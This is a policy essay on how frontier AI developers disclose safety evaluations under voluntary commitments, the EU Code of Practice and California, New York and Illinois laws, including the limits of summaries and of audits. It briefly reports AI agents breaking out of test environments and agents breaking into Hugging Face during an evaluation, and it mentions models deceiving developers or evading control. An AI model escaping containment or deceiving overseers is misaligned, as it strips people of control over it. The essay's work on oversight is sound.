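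Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also reverses the roles in STREAM, where an outsider vouches for information that the developer withholds. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are valuable, but OpenAI can still keep an employee's warning out of the report by refusing to confirm it, if Apollo can't establish it independently.

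Employees may also be reluctant to give such warnings. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an evaluator will learn less from interviews if staff fear that an honest answer could get them fired. Future agreements should state what employees may tell evaluators and protect employees who share it.

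So far, the new arrangements add little to what outsiders can learn about tests for biological weapons. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it has the lowest level of access and can't publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic says it will consider expanding both access and publication rights after the review.

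## What must developers publish, and when?

Before 2026, developers published model cards mainly because they had promised to. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed with the White House to publish a report on every significant new model. Each report would cover the model's capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations, including any dangerous-capability evaluations the company could responsibly disclose. The promise applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others available in mid-2023, and set no deadline.

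In May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before a February 2025 summit in Paris. They also promised to be open about how they applied the frameworks, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. METR counted only twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025.

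Neither set of commitments included a penalty or named anyone to judge whether a company had complied. Three releases in 2025 show how much discretion this left companies.

| Model | Release | Documentation | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card in mid-April, full technical report in June | The first release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card at release | It was not a frontier model |
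| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | None in public |

Google said it would publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model became generally available. But by March it had already opened the experimental version to people with free accounts, so anyone who wanted help with a weapon could try it. A public trial is a sensible way to find faults, but the developer should publish the card when the trial begins.

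OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was less intelligent than o3, which already had a card. This carry-over argument may have been right, but to support it, OpenAI would have had to publish both models' scores on the same dangerous-capability tests. The argument also fits poorly with the 2023 promise, which covered models more powerful than GPT-4.

xAI took six weeks to publish a card for Grok 4. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, wrote in July that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If xAI had the results by then, it could have published them at little cost. If it didn't, it had released the model before finishing the assessment.

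### Cards in 2026

The largest Western developers now do better. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, when it announced the models. Google's two documents on Gemini 4 Argon run to 231 pages, compared with six for its first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI has also published system cards, including one for Grok 4.20, although a card published promptly can still omit most of what a reader needs.

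There is much less evidence about Meta and leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of release dates and card dates for 2026, so any claim about whether these companies have caught up would be a guess. The question matters most for DeepSeek and Alibaba because they often publish their models' weights. If a late card reveals a danger, a developer can restrict a model it hosts online, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

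### The European Union's Model Report

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models. None of these four duties requires providers to publish anything. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

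Providers can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Regulators assume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, while other companies have to prove their compliance another way. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter.

Under that chapter, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model it puts on the market, although one report may cover several closely related models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the report to a model card. The contents are similar, but the signatory writes the report for the AI Office rather than the public.

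| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | The model's design, training and capabilities, the differences between its versions, the principles it should follow, and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) |
| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | A detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which it would fail, and how the company made the decision |
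| 7.3 Evidence | Evaluation methods and results, sample outputs, safeguards and their limitations, and plans for developing the model over the next six months |
| 7.4 External reports | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no outside evaluator |
| 7.5 Wider changes | Anything about the model that alters the general risk, such as written reasoning that people find harder to follow |
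| 7.6 Updates | A revised report when the justification weakens, with a changelog, and regular renewal for the most capable models |
| 7.7 Delivery | Unredacted access for the AI Office, unless national security law requires redactions |

The most useful requirement is for the developer to state what would invalidate its justification for releasing a model. For example, a developer that justifies a release on the grounds that its classifiers block almost all dangerous requests might state that this justification fails if someone finds a jailbreak that works across many tasks. Under Measure 7.6, such a jailbreak is a ground for updating the report. Because the developer committed itself in advance, it will find it harder to explain the jailbreak away.

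Measure 7.3 requires developers to report most of what an expert would want to know about an evaluation. They must describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare scores across model versions, across test settings and, where applicable, with human baselines. They must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is fully elicited. The required level of detail is close to STREAM's, and the measure covers cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control as well as chemical and biological weapons.

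The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random choice prevents a developer from showing only its best examples, but five samples can miss a fault. If a broken tool spoiled 30 per cent of the attempts, five samples would include a spoiled attempt 83 per cent of the time. If it spoiled 10 per cent, they would include one only 41 per cent of the time, and the AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so for any evaluation that a release decision depends on.

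A developer that deliberately and materially changes a model, for example by adding tools or giving it more computation, must finish a new assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this six-month update if the model hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. Each update needs a version number and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

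The AI Office should normally have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may take up to 15 business days longer, as long as it immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and the wider changes in risk. The supporting evidence could therefore arrive three weeks after launch, which is only a week before the next launch for a company that releases a model every four weeks.

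The public is entitled to much less. The European Commission's Code asks signatories to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information. A company may publish the full report, and the Code suggests a public link as one way to deliver it. But a company that prefers secrecy can argue that no summary is necessary, and outsiders who haven't seen the report will struggle to show otherwise.

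### Enforcement since August 2026

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

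The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of that set, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

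If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the office is building secure test environments for this purpose and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its own tests would be a valuable check on the Model Reports, since even an unredacted report contains only what the developer measured.

The Commission has also said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said this on 11 September, when a journalist asked what the Act could do about the incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). No fine or recall of a frontier model seems to have followed by early December. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) cites one industry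 executive who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

Outsiders have few ways to start an investigation. The Commission's general complaints tool doesn't cover breaches of model providers' duties. People who work with a provider can report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on its model can file a complaint. An outside biologist who finds a serious flaw in a published card can use neither channel.

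The AI Office also needs enough people to read what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would fall under the rules. If ten of them each filed a 200-page report every month, the unit would receive 24,000 pages a year.

### California's transparency report

California's law is less demanding but gives the public a firmer right to information. Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

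Every frontier developer must include basic facts:

- its website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them

A large frontier developer, one whose revenue including affiliates was above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all of this in a model card, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation.

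A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers the main subjects of dangerous-capability evaluations, but a developer could leave out a test of smaller attacks.

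The law might have dealt with all three problem releases of 2025, if the models had been above the computing threshold. Google could have argued that its experimental release needed no report yet, because the law makes an exception for access given primarily to develop or evaluate a model. That argument would have been hard to sustain for a version open to people with free accounts, since many of them would simply have been using it. A developer can't exempt a model by declaring that it isn't at the frontier, because the law's definition depends on computation. A card published six weeks after release would also be too late under the law.

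The requirement is less clear for modified versions, because the law doesn't define "substantially modified". A large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a change is large enough to require a new report. Developers can therefore set a high threshold, much as they can in their own rules for reassessment. But they must publish the rule, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days if they materially change it, so outsiders can at least compare a release with the rule.

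Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a missing report, a misleading statement or a failure to follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic facts, but they don't face this penalty.

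### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a transparency report with the same contents as California's. The act's text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, while California asks only how the developer approaches it. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years, and share the cost of running the office. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for each violation after the first.

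The new office can also write regulations, and may consider adding reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. This power may turn out to be New York's most important contribution to model cards. Without a new law, the office could, for instance, require developers to publish the number of questions, the model version tested and a baseline for each evaluation, though it has no duty to do so.

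Illinois goes further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers' summaries must be machine-readable, which neither California's law nor New York's requires, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If developers used consistent formats, software could collect their claims automatically and flag what was missing, but the law doesn't prescribe a common format. Making summaries machine-readable also doesn't make vague claims more specific.

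The larger change comes in 2028, when Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's original bill included an audit requirement and California's expert group had recommended audits, but both legislatures left them out of the final laws, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

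The auditor must have access to experts in frontier-model safety, and the developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe its methods and disclose any conflicts of interest and any material failures to comply. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

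Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its framework. If the framework promises an uplift study for every new model, an auditor can find out whether the developer ran one, but almost any test would satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing". The audit also happens only once a year. Anthropic released cards at a rate of about 13 a year in the second half of 2026, so an audit may examine some of them long after users have moved on to other models.

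### The four regimes compared

| | EU, under the Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits January 2028 |
| Document | Model Report | Transparency report, which can be part of a card | As in California | As in California, plus an annual audit report |
| Audience | AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary | Public | Public | Public |
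| Timing | By market release, with up to 15 business days' delay for the full report | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment; audit report within 30 days of receipt |
| Evaluation detail | Methods, results, elicitation, baselines and at least five random samples per evaluation | Summaries of assessments and results | As in California, but the regulator may add to it | As in California, in machine-readable form |
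| Modified models | Updated report before a deliberate material change reaches the market | New report for a "substantially modified" version | As in California | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

Penalties are much larger in Europe than in California. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million in Europe. In California, a $1 million penalty would be less than half an hour's revenue for the same company. The company might still fear the publicity of a lawsuit, but the penalty itself would hardly affect a decision about a launch.

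### Why a summary is not enough

The regulator with the most detailed evidence, the AI Office, may share little of it with the public. The American states guarantee the public a document but ask for very little in it. A large developer might try to meet the requirement for summaries with a paragraph like this invented one:

> Under our framework, we assessed the model for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It did not reach any of our thresholds for catastrophic risk. An outside evaluator took part in the cyber assessment. We applied our standard safeguards and completed an internal review before release.

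The paragraph mentions the assessments, their results, the outside party and the other steps. It omits what the tests measured, which version of the model the company tested, whether that version refused to answer, how well a person would have done on the same tests, and how close the model came to a threshold. Without these details, readers can't check whether the conclusion was right.

No court seems to have ruled on how much a summary must contain, and an Attorney General could argue that these four sentences fall short. But the laws only encourage developers to match the industry's best practice, so a company could comply by publishing hundreds of pages or a single paragraph.

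The ban on misleading statements is less effective than it could be because vague claims are hard to disprove. The laws punish false statements but require few specific ones, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to be vague. Requiring specific facts would remove the legal advantage of vagueness.

A short disclosure rule could require developers to publish six things about each evaluation that a release decision depended on: the version tested, the safeguards in place, the number of tasks, the score with its uncertainty, a baseline, and the result that would have changed the decision. A developer that had tested its model properly would already have this information.

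### Models in use before release

Developers usually publish a model card when they release a product, but some of the dangers start earlier, and a duty that begins at release would not cover them. Thieves can steal the weights of a model that only employees use. A developer can use such a model to speed up its own research without ever releasing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

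The three state laws address the problem through confidential reports. Large developers must send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In New York, a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California the developer can choose one and inform the agency. The summaries are exempt from public-records laws, so officials may know about a dangerous internal model months before the public does. However, a summary gives them little evidence to check the developer's judgement.

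Under the European Code, signatories run lighter evaluations throughout development, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. The Code's rules on incidents are better because they cover the model's whole life cycle. Signatories are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. In California, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A break-in that hurt nobody might not count unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

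Even in Europe, it is uncertain which incidents developers must report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required developers to report the Hugging Face incident, but may not require them to report similar ones in future.

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information confidential, since details of an unreleased model could help rivals, and thieves would know which company to attack if it announced an exceptional capability. But the public shares the risk from a stolen model or an escaped agent whether or not the developer ever sells the model. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to give the regulator a full report once an internal model reaches a threshold, and to give the public a short notice naming the danger and the safeguards. If even the short notice would attract attackers, the regulator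 could let the developer delay it for a fixed period. Anthropic's August risk report, which covered a model the company had no plans to release, shows that a developer can disclose more than the law requires.

### Industry's objections to detailed duties

Developers accept some transparency laws, but more detailed duties meet more resistance. Anthropic backed SB 53 before it became law and called it a "trust-but-verify" approach, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law firm also cites analysts who thought the governor was more likely to approve the bill because it required standard disclosures rather than particular engineering methods. When Meta refused to sign the European Code, it complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went well beyond the Act.

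Detailed rules could lock in testing methods while the science is still young. A law that required a particular multiple-choice test in 2024 would now force developers to run a saturated one. This is a strong argument against requiring particular tests, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to disclose particular facts, because readers will need to know the number of tasks and which model version was tested whatever the test is. Regulators can also revise rules more quickly than legislatures can, and the chairs of the Code's working groups recommended reviewing it about every two years.

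The objection that reporting costs too much is stronger for small companies than for large ones. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but the chairs cite estimates that it could cover hundreds within a few years. Many of those would be far behind the frontier, and full reports on them would waste the time of their developers and of the AI Office. The chairs therefore want the Commission to raise the threshold or use other criteria, which would solve this problem without reducing what the leading developers have to report. The Code also lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail.

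Companies also fear that reports will leak trade secrets or dangerous knowledge. The laws let developers redact public documents for these reasons, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. The regulator still needs strong security. However, few of the facts that outsiders most need, such as the size of a test, fall into either category.

American developers also complain about having to follow several overlapping state laws. The burden is small for transparency reports, because California, New York and Illinois require nearly the same contents and all accept a model card. One card could satisfy all three states if it is detailed enough and includes machine-readable summaries for Illinois. The laws differ more on audits and on incident reports, which are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

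A federal standard could replace some of these duties. In California and New York, a developer can rely on an approved federal standard only for incident reporting. Illinois would accept one in place of its whole law if the standard also required equivalent independent audits. This condition prevents a federal standard without such audits from replacing the state's, and it gives companies that want a single set of rules a reason to support a standard that includes them.
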